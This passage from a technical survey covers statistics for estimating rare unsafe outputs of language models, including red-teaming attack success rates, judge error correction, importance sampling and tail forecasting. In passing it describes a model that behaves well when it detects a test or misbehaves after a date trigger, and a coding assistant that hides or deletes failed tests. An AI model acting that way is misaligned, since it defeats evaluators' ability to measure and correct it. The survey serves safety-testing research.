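Suppose each of n completions is unsafe with probability r, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

If n independent completions are all safe, the 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate r satisfies (1 − r)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) = −2.996. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 safe completions the upper bound is still 1%, and a bound of one in a million needs 3 million safe completions. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

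The bound limits how high the failure rate could be but doesn't estimate it. A model that fails once in a billion completions would almost certainly pass a test of 300, but a model that fails once in 200 would pass it 22% of the time. Even if a benchmark of 1,000 completions finds no failures, the bound is 0.3%, or three million failures per billion completions.

### When a test finds a few

If k of the n completions are unsafe, the exact binomial interval gives the range of rates compatible with that count. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would:

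Σ C(n, i) rᵢₒw^i (1 − rᵢₒw)^(n−i) = 0.025, summed from i = k to n

Σ C(n, i) rₕᵢ^i (1 − rₕᵢ)^(n−i) = 0.025, summed from i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i completions out of n. The table gives the results for a million completions.

| Unsafe completions found | 95% interval for the rate, per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
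| 100 | 81 to 122 |

The first row has an upper limit of 3.7 instead of 3 because this interval allows 2.5% for error on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side.

The relative width of the interval depends almost entirely on the number of failures. Ten failures in 10,000 completions give the same interval, 4.8 to 18.4, but per 10,000 completions. Estimating a rate to within about 20% takes roughly a hundred failures, or a hundred million completions if the rate is one in a million.

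Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a simpler interval for ordinary benchmarks, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval works badly when failures are rare. For one failure in a million completions, it runs from −0.96 to 2.96 per million, which includes impossible negative rates.

### Many completions from few prompts

These formulas assume independent completions, but repeated answers to one prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. Model B from the earlier example fails one time in a hundred on one prompt in 10,000, which gives it an unsafe rate of one in a million. If a developer samples one completion for each of 3 million random prompts, the chance of at least one failure is 95%, as the rule of three implies.

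If the developer instead samples 10,000 completions for each of 300 prompts, the total is still 3 million, but there is a 97% chance that none of the prompts is weak and the test finds no failures. In the other 3% of cases, it finds about a hundred. If the test finds no failures, the rule of three applies to the 300 prompts, so probably fewer than 1% of prompts are weak enough for 10,000 completions to expose them.

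Miller splits the variance of a test average into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. With n questions and K answers to each, it is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Sampling more completions per prompt reduces only the part of the variance that is divided by K. For Model B, the two parts are equal at about 99 completions per prompt, so the developer soon gains more from new prompts. Model A has the same small elicitation probability on every prompt, so repeating a prompt is as informative as using a new one. The developer does not know in advance whether the model being tested is more like A or B.

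Related prompts also reduce the number of independent observations in a test. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for questions that shared a passage. Similarly, a safety benchmark that puts each of 50 harmful requests into 20 attack templates has 1,000 prompts, but far fewer independent ones.

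### What an attack success rate measures

In red teaming, people or programs try to provoke unsafe completions, and researchers usually report the share of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that researchers often compare these rates when they should not. A success rate depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attackers pursue and what the attackers may do. For example, if an attack works on 1% of attempts, a study that allows one attempt per request will report 1%. A study that allows 50 attempts per request, and counts the request as a success if any of them works, will report about 40%, and a larger sample would not remove the difference.

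An attack success rate also doesn't show how often a model fails in use, because that depends on how much real traffic resembles the attack prompts. Suppose a model fails on 40% of a set of attack prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 in real traffic resembles them, such prompts add 40 failures per million completions to the unsafe rate. If one in 10 million does, they add 0.04. The test doesn't measure this share of traffic, so the developer has to get it from another source. Attack prompts also miss failures that occur without an attacker, such as an invented drug dose in reply to a sincere question.

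A single confirmed successful attack proves that the failure is possible, which is often what red teamers want to know. An unsuccessful search shows only that the attackers did not find a failure with the effort they made.

### Early red teaming across model sizes

An early study compared attack success across both model size and training method. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on Anthropic models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions:

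- a plain language model
- a model prompted with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a model that wrote 16 replies and offered the two that a scoring model rated least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to raise that score

Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation. The researchers also recorded the worst harmlessness score of any reply in the conversation.

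On the harmlessness score, the models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, and the other three versions showed no trend. On the workers' ratings, no version showed a clear trend with size. The two measures may disagree because reinforcement learning trained the models on the same score that the researchers used to test them. The version that filtered its replies was the hardest to attack at every size, partly because its replies were evasive.

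Loss normally falls as models get larger, but the plain models' resistance to attack stayed flat, which is evidence against a simple link between loss and resistance. In Anthropic's earlier toxicity tests, by contrast, larger models did worse. Safety training improved the average score, but some very harmful replies remained in the tail of the distribution.

The study provides little evidence about rare failures, since workers rated about 35% of attacks as successful. About 50 workers made 80% of the attacks, but the main results were the same in an analysis that accounted for this. Reviewers of 1,000 conversations often disagreed about which attacks had worked. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

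### Telling two models apart

To test whether lower loss brings fewer failures, a developer has to compare the unsafe rates of different models. The number of completions needed from each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)) / (r₁ − r₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which is called the power. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the same kind of approximation.

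Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from half that rate takes about 470,000 completions per model, which would yield about 47 failures from one model and 24 from the other. If the rates are one in a million and half that, the test takes 47 million completions per model. Smaller differences take many more completions to detect. At 1 in 10,000, detecting a 10% reduction takes about 15 million per model.

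In Hutter's theory, errors fall in proportion to the removable loss, so halving the error rate requires halving that loss. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, this takes about 50 times as much training computation. Even if the theory held for unsafe completions, 470,000 completions would be enough to detect a difference only between models at least that far apart in training computation.

Miller recommends giving both models the same prompts, which can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose one model always fails on 1 prompt in 10,000, and the other always fails on half of those same prompts. Analysing the results in pairs cuts the number needed from 470,000 to about 157,000. Pairing does not reduce the number if every prompt has the same small chance of producing a failure.

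Chang and colleagues found that separate training runs on the same data can have different failure rates, so two models are also too few to test the hypothesis. Testing three runs at each of five levels of loss would require labeling about 7 million completions.

### Judges that raise false alarms

Nobody can read millions of completions, so developers use an automated judge to flag unsafe ones. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 1 in 100,000, and the judge catches every unsafe completion but also flags 0.1% of the safe ones. In a million completions, it flags about 10 unsafe completions and 1,000 safe ones. If another model fails half as often, the judge flags about 1,005 of its completions instead of 1,010. Either count typically varies by about 32 by chance, so a difference of 5 is too small to detect reliably.

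Real judges can have higher error rates than this. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on 1,040 responses by two Llama models to attack prompts. One of the researchers had labelled 48 harmful and 992 not harmful. The table shows four of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Missed, out of 48 | False alarms, out of 992 |
|---|---|---|
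| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 (2.7%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 (2.0%) |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 (0.6%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 (4.5%) |

Ordinary conversations are probably easier to judge than responses to attacks, and another person might have labelled some responses differently. Some of the disagreement also comes from definitions, since the phrase search counts anything that is not a refusal, while other evaluators require text that could do harm.

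The choice of evaluator affected which model looked safer. Llama-2 had a higher attack success rate than Llama-3 under the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%) but a lower one under OpenAI Moderation (3.5% against 7.7%). Only the OpenAI Moderation difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the human labels showed little difference (4.2% against 5.0%). OpenAI Moderation had flagged many of Llama-3's refusals, mostly replies to requests about bombs or other weapons.

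### Correcting for the judge's errors

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect diagnostic tests. If the judge flags a share f of all completions, the corrected rate is

r = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

FPR is the share of safe completions the judge flags, and TPR is the share of unsafe completions it flags. In the example, f is 0.101%, FPR is 0.1% and TPR is 100%, so the formula gives the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

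That works because the example specifies the judge's error rates exactly. In practice, people estimate them by labelling a calibration set. If they find that the judge flagged ten of 10,000 safe completions, the exact interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.048% to 0.184%. The corrected rate could then be anything from zero to about fifty times the true rate.

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

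[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + r² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe completions in the calibration set. For rare failures the m₀ term is the obstacle. To bring its contribution to the standard error down to half the true rate, people would have to label about 40 million safe completions. In labelling that many completions at random they would find about 400 real failures themselves, and would not need the judge.

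Estimating TPR is also difficult, because 10,000 random completions would probably contain no failures. A developer can use known failures from red teaming instead. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works with a different mix of safe and unsafe examples, as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether a completion is unsafe.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to doubt that condition. The study collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance at telling which of these outputs were harmful, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the type of harm. Flagged outputs are harder to classify than most, so the same judges should do better on ordinary text.

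Comparing models adds another risk, because a judge's error rates can differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined calibrating a judge on one model and reusing the result for another. On a set of biology questions, the judges separated right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen 2.5 7B than for Gemma 3 12B, and a shared calibration gave high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one. When failures are rare, even a tiny difference in error rates can distort the comparison. If the judge flags 0.10% of one model's safe completions and 0.11% of another's, the second model gets 100 more false flags per million, ten times the number of real failures in the example.

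More refined statistics help mainly when failures are common. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit, with a margin for uncertainty about the judge. Their main example uses a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Even there, every practical method was clearly less powerful than one given the judge's exact error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the judge's error rates to ranges that the human labels support. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence. Both reductions are far too small to replace millions of labels.

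For rare failures, it is more practical to have people review everything the judge flags. In the example, they would read about 1,010 completions per million and find the ten real failures. This review removes false alarms but doesn't find failures the judge missed, so the resulting count is a lower bound on the number of failures in the sample.

### Ten thousand answers to the same question

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test can miss when it uses only one answer per prompt. They gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful queries without jailbreaks. Each model answered every query once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and then 10,000 times with random sampling. The StrongREJECT judge scored every answer. The table shows the share of queries with at least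 one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Which model looked safer depended on the number of samples per query. With fewer samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples the order reversed. This can happen when one model's failures are concentrated on fewer queries. A query with a 1 in 2,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer nearly always looks safe after one sample but almost never after 10,000.

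False alarms may account for part of the right-hand column. If the judge flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of queries would appear there even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. Assuming an even spread over queries, the false-alarm rate on Olmo-3-7B was at most about 2 in 100,000, even if every flag was a mistake. The rate may have been higher on other models' answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people found that many of the outputs this judge had flagged were harmless, and the researchers advise collecting several flagged outputs per request before counting an attack as successful.

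The results also apply only to the exact wording of the queries. With a more efficient estimator, Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Qwen2.5-7B had a 1 in 5,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, and the worst of 25 rewordings raised it to 45%.

The sampling took more than 15 million completions for 313 queries and five models. Even so, by the rule of three, a query with no harmful answer in 10,000 completions could have an elicitation probability of 3 in 10,000.

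## Estimating probabilities too small to sample

A developer using direct sampling needs about 3 million completions, all of them safe, to show that a failure rate is probably below one in a million. Some newer methods aim to estimate such rates from a few hundred or a few thousand samples. Most of them make the failure artificially common and then adjust the estimate to correct for this. The newer methods have worked fairly well where researchers could check the estimates by brute force, which for whole chatbot responses means rates down to about one in 10,000. At lower rates, an estimate can be far too low without any sign that it is wrong.

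### Why very rare failures matter

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the problem low-probability estimation. A developer specifies a distribution D of inputs, a model M, and a test C that returns 1 if an output is a failure and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

when that probability is too small for the number of samples the developer can afford. The model in this definition always gives the same output to the same input, so its failures come from rare prompts.

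A failure that is rare in training can become common after release. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that training a model for good average performance can fail to control rare events. Suppose a model fails only on a kind of request that makes up one in 100 million training prompts. If users later discover that kind of request and it grows to one in 1,000 prompts, the failure rate rises 100,000-fold, even though the model has not changed.

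The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that cause failures and developers train the model on them. This helps mainly with failures that the testers can find. Users may try other prompts, attackers may search harder, and a capable model might behave well whenever it detected a test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates in its documents, but other details, such as an implausible president, might reveal the test. If testers filled in those details at random, a tiny fraction of the documents would be convincing. Sampling would probably miss that fraction, but a good estimation method might still show that the failure was possible.

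Any estimate also depends on the test for failure. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a weaker, trusted model as the judge and giving it more time than the model it checks. If the judge can never recognise some harmful actions, the estimate leaves them out.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often an event happens under one distribution by sampling from another, the proposal distribution, where it happens more often. Write p(y) for the probability that the model under test generates a response y, and q(y) for the probability of that response under the proposal. With k responses drawn from the proposal, the estimated unsafe rate is

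(1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

where h(yᵢ) is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The ratio p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ) is the response's weight, which corrects for how much more or less often the proposal generates it.

Suppose a model responds unsafely to some prompt once in 10,000 attempts. Then 500 ordinary samples have a 95% chance of containing no unsafe response. If we instead sample from a proposal that responds unsafely 10% of the time, 500 samples should contain about 50 unsafe responses. If each of these responses is a thousand times more likely under the proposal than under the original model, each has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000.

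In this ideal case, the standard error is about 13% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need about 560,000 samples to match that, over a thousand times as many. In practice, the reduction in samples is much smaller because the weights of unsafe responses differ.

Long responses make this worse because a response's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio typically differs from 1 by about 10%, independently of the others, the weights typically vary by a factor of about 4 over 200 tokens and about 90 over 2,000.

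### A proposal that misses some failures

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average if the proposal can produce every failure the original model can, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose again that the true unsafe rate is one in 10,000, and that 90% of the unsafe responses are dangerous instructions and 10% are insults. The proposal produces insults in 10% of its responses, but dangerous instructions in only one in a million.

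Out of 500 samples, about 50 are insults, each with a weight of 0.0001, so the estimate is one in 100,000, a tenth of the true probability. There is also a 0.05% chance that one of the samples contains dangerous instructions. That sample would have a weight of 90 and raise the estimate to 18%, which is 1,800 times the true probability.

These rare overestimates balance the many underestimates, so the method is correct on average. But a tester who repeated the experiment ten times would almost certainly get ten estimates near one in 100,000. Agreement between runs is therefore no evidence that a proposal covers every kind of failure.

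The best possible proposal would generate only failures, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so one sample would be enough. Building such a proposal is generally impossible, but a practical one should aim to approximate it. Hilton contrasts this with adversarial training against a particular attacker, who needs only one way to cause a failure, whereas a good estimate requires a representative sample of all the ways.

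### Single tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton compared several methods in a setting where they could find the true probabilities. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight simple distributions of inputs, such as random English words or hexadecimal digits. They estimated the probability of a harmless event, in which the model ranked a particular target token as the most likely to come next.

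The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to estimate the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so direct sampling would usually not have produced the target token even once.

Both importance-sampling methods change the distribution of inputs. Token-by-token sampling treats every position separately and raises the probability of each input token according to how much that token tends to raise the target's score. Random-walk sampling changes one token at a time and favours inputs that give the target a high score, so it can make use of combinations of tokens, as when a target becomes likely only if the last two input tokens match.

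Wu and Hilton also tested two forms of activation extrapolation, which uses the network's activations on ordinary inputs to estimate how often activations would reach values that produce the target. It does not require finding an input that produces the target. The simple version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each input's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,000 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target.

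If the true probability is r and the estimate is e, the score is r/e − ln(r/e) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average scores over the eight distributions.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
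| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. Its random-walk version did best in the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Results varied a lot between distributions. In the four-layer model, the random walk scored 0.55 on a simple pattern-completion prompt, compared with 2.30 for token-by-token sampling (lower is better), but it did worse on Spanish text (2.19 against 1.66).

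Quadratic logit decomposition assumes that its two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. With many more samples, it improved but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling, so the false assumption was limiting it.

Importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the event. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that is easy to compute. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the codes behave like random numbers, so the probability of any one of them is easy to estimate.

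These experiments differ greatly from a safety test because the words in real prompts depend on one another and most harmful outputs are many tokens long. A developer could block any single token that was dangerous.

### How the choice of score changed the ranking

Some methods often returned exactly zero, which would make Wu and Hilton's score infinite, so they passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve that turned zeros into small positive numbers. Fitting the curve required the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester would not have in practice.

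Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, score the raw estimates instead. With r and e as before, their basic penalty is

r^(α−2) × ∫ (t − r)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = r to t = e

The tiny number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The constant α sets how much more the formula penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At α = 1.5, it penalizes both about equally. At α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula reduces to Wu and Hilton's score.

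Parulekar and Liu also propose a multilevel method, which estimates a rare event's probability in stages. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target token. It keeps the best 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and changes the copies at random without letting any score fall below the cut-off for that 40%. It then repeats this with a higher cut-off. An event that takes ten stages has a probability of about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 10,000, and a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 stages.

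The table shows the average penalties at α = 1.5.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel method | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Token-by-token importance sampling | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 456 | 453 | 380 |

The two importance-sampling methods fell behind quadratic logit decomposition, mainly because they often found no triggering input and returned zero. At this setting, the penalty is about 3 for an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten and about 330 for an estimate of zero for a one-in-10-million event. A larger ε would reduce the penalty for zero estimates, so the size of the gap depends partly on the choice of ε. Still, an estimate of zero for a failure that does occur is a serious error in safety testing, and the fitted curve had largely hidden it. Parulekar and Liu also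 corrected a bug in the earlier code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved its results.

The best method depends on which errors matter most. At α = 2, where the penalty for underestimates is much larger, quadratic logit decomposition beat the multilevel method at every size because it tends to overestimate. The true probabilities are also uncertain, since an event with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the least certain cases, the multilevel method no longer consistently beat quadratic logit decomposition at α = 1.5.

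The multilevel method took 300 to 400 times as long as quadratic logit decomposition and about three to seven times as long as importance sampling. It also relies on a fitted distribution of activations and may reach activations that no real text would produce. In a check on hexadecimal inputs, 1 of 12 estimates was at least a thousand times too low, compared with 11 of 12 when the researchers replaced the fitted distribution with a bell curve, which has thinner tails.

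### Estimates from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center hopes eventually to estimate risk by analysing how a network works, without having to find a failure. Suppose an output is harmful only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others. The probability of harm is then 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Someone who understood the features could calculate this probability, even though it is far too small to measure by direct sampling.

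One approach is to approximate the distribution of activations in one layer, use it to approximate the distribution in the next, and continue to the output. The group considers this fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how the network computed each value. In one of the group's examples, a network computes the same unpredictable yes-or-no value twice and checks whether the two results match. They always do, but a layer-by-layer estimate treats them as independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50%.

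Since the experiments on language models, the group has turned to simpler networks with random weights. Hilton reports a method that beats sampling for a network with one layer. He also describes a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which holds that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the quantity's underlying structure should do at least as well, though the method may have to be given that structure. Wilson Wu and colleagues showed in 2026 that such methods can beat sampling in wide random networks, including for some rare events, according to Parulekar and Liu. Trained language models have far more structure to find, and Hilton says the group has not demonstrated the principle in realistic transformers.

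### Sampling from a less safe variant

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole chatbot answers. They held each prompt fixed, so their method measures rare outputs instead of rare prompts. They sampled answers from a less safe variant of the model under test, which they kept fairly close to the original. A more extreme variant gives more harmful answers, but its answers also differ more from the original model's, which makes the importance weights more variable. For each model, they used a tenth of the queries to choose the variant that should give the steadiest estimates.

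Angell and colleagues tested their method on the 313 harmful queries that they had already put to five models 10,000 times each. Estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with the direct counts. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

The comparison left out queries that had produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, so it can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. Some estimates are much lower. For a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. The true probability may be that low, or the variant may rarely produce the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 would give.

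The method also worked on questions that did not ask for anything harmful. Angell and colleagues used 20 questions that invited a model to flatter the user and 20 that invited it to fabricate. One of the fabrication questions was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. On two models, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. The advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer than fabrication.

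Importance sampling does not remove the judge's false alarms. In the earlier example with 500 samples, a safe answer has a weight of about 1.1, because the original model gives safe answers slightly more often than the proposal does. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer, that answer would add 0.0022 to the estimate, which is 22 times the true rate. However, people can easily read the 50 or so flagged answers and remove the mistakes.

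Direct sampling supported the finding that innocently rewording a query can greatly change these estimates. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each. In a test of 100 queries, with 100 answers sampled for each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and to 61% of their worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the shares were 5% and 31%.

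The researchers also used their estimates to predict the risk from new queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if one query in 1,000 exceeds τ, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 new queries include at least one that does. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries, and their predictions for the other 70% were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because the random division almost certainly put rewordings of the same question in both groups. The method can't predict probabilities higher than any in the 30% sample unless the forecaster fits a curve, such as the Gumbel distribution, to the tail.

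### Extrapolating between two models

A tester can also use a less safe variant to extrapolate the original model's failure rate. Before a model chooses a token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible token. Averaging the logits of the original and the variant in different proportions produces a series of models between them. The tester can measure the failure rate of the models that fail often enough for their failures to be counted, then extend the trend to the original. If the rate is 10% when the original has 40% of the weight, 1% at 60% and 0.1% at 80%, extending the trend gives an estimate of 0.01% for the original.

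A simple case gives some reason to expect a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If a single choice between two tokens decided whether the model complied, the log odds of compliance would change linearly with the weight. A whole answer involves many choices, so the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold for other models or behaviours.

In 2026, researchers tried this on Qwen3 4B, using harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row. They wanted to identify which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. It also beat a basic form of importance sampling that lacked the tuning Angell and colleagues used. But the test measured only how well each method ranked the requests, and a method can rank them perfectly even if all its estimated rates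 are ten times too low.

A more basic objection is that the variant may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose a coding assistant hides a failed test in one of every 100,000 tasks and deletes a failed test in one of every million. Its less safe variant often deletes failed tests but almost never hides them. As the variant gets more weight, only deletions become common. The trend then predicts a failure rate of about one in a million, but the true rate is 11 times as high. Importance sampling with the same variant would have a similar problem.

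One proposed remedy is to limit how much more likely any token can become than it is under the original model. The tester also needs a limit for the whole answer, because if each token can become twice as likely, a 100-token answer can become 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

### Measuring models of known loss

The estimator from Angell and colleagues is the most suitable of these methods for testing whether lower pretraining loss brings fewer rare failures. It works on whole answers and on any behaviour a judge can recognise, and its results agreed with direct counts on five models.

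Angell and colleagues did not compare failure rates with loss. Their five models come from four developers and differ in training data, tokeniser and post-training, so such a comparison would be confounded. Wu and Hilton used three models with the same training data and vocabulary, but they chose each model's target tokens from the same range of probabilities. This removes most of any difference in how often the models produce rare outputs, so their results can't show whether such outputs become rarer as loss falls. Parulekar and Liu used the same models and range.

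Researchers could test the question directly on the DataDecide models, which include several pretraining runs for each data recipe. They would measure every model's loss on the same text, give all the models the same post-training, and estimate elicitation probabilities for the same large set of prompts. For failure rates near one in 10,000, comparing three runs at each of five levels of loss would take about 7 million completions by sampling, or 350,000 to 700,000 if the 10- to 20-fold reduction carried over.

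That saving applies only to rare outputs. If a model's failures come from rare prompts, as Model B's did, the researchers still have to include those prompts, because reweighting the answers to other prompts would not reveal those failures.

Each model would also need its own less safe variant. If the variants of the lower-loss models missed more kinds of failure, those models would look safer than they are. To check for this, researchers could sample every model directly on some prompts with failure rates near one in 1,000, where 10,000 answers should contain about ten failures. For rarer failures, they could repeat the estimate with a very different variant. A large difference between the two estimates would suggest that at least one variant had missed some failures, but the estimates could also agree because both variants had missed the same ones.

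## Forecasting failures in use from smaller tests

Developers can forecast some failures of a finished model from a test much smaller than its later use. One method uses the riskiest prompts in the test to estimate how risky the worst prompt will be among many more. Another runs the new model on a sample of past user conversations and counts the failures. Both have had some success, but they rely on the model's own outputs, so developers can't use them until the model exists. Neither uses pretraining loss, so their success is not evidence that loss predicts failures.

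### A line through the ten riskiest prompts

Angell and colleagues could predict risks only up to the highest elicitation probability in their sample. Jones and colleagues went beyond the sample by fitting a line to its riskiest prompts. They forecast the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest a developer should expect among n prompts.

Elicitation probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude, so the method first turns each probability p into a score:

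ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If the behaviour is one specific harmful answer, −ln p is the model's total loss on that answer. Riskier prompts have higher scores. A probability of one in a million gives a loss of 13.8 nats and a score of −2.63, and a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a score of 0.37.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of record values, shows that the highest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

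ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Suppose a developer measures 1,000 prompts. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, the tenth highest is one in a million, and the scores of the ten highest prompts lie on a straight line. About one prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest probability and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest, so a is −5.68 and b is −19.52.

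| Number of prompts | Score on the line | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (the test) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

Each tenfold increase in prompts divides −ln p by 1.5. If the developer had drawn one completion from each of the 1,000 prompts, all 1,000 completions would almost certainly have been safe. But if the line holds, the worst of 100,000 prompts should fail about once in 60 attempts, and drawing one completion from each of those prompts would have about a 12% chance of producing at least one failure.

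Small differences in the ten scores can change the forecast a lot. If the highest probability in the test had been one in 100,000 and the ten scores had still fallen on a line, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been about one in 3,000.

Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel pattern partly by analogy with pretraining. In scaling laws, the logarithm of average loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of training computation rises. Trying more prompts to find the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so the loss on the harmful answer might fall similarly. Because the analogy concerns one fixed model's loss on a harmful answer, it gives no reason to expect that a model with lower average loss on ordinary text will fail more or less often.

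### Errors compared with a fit to all prompts

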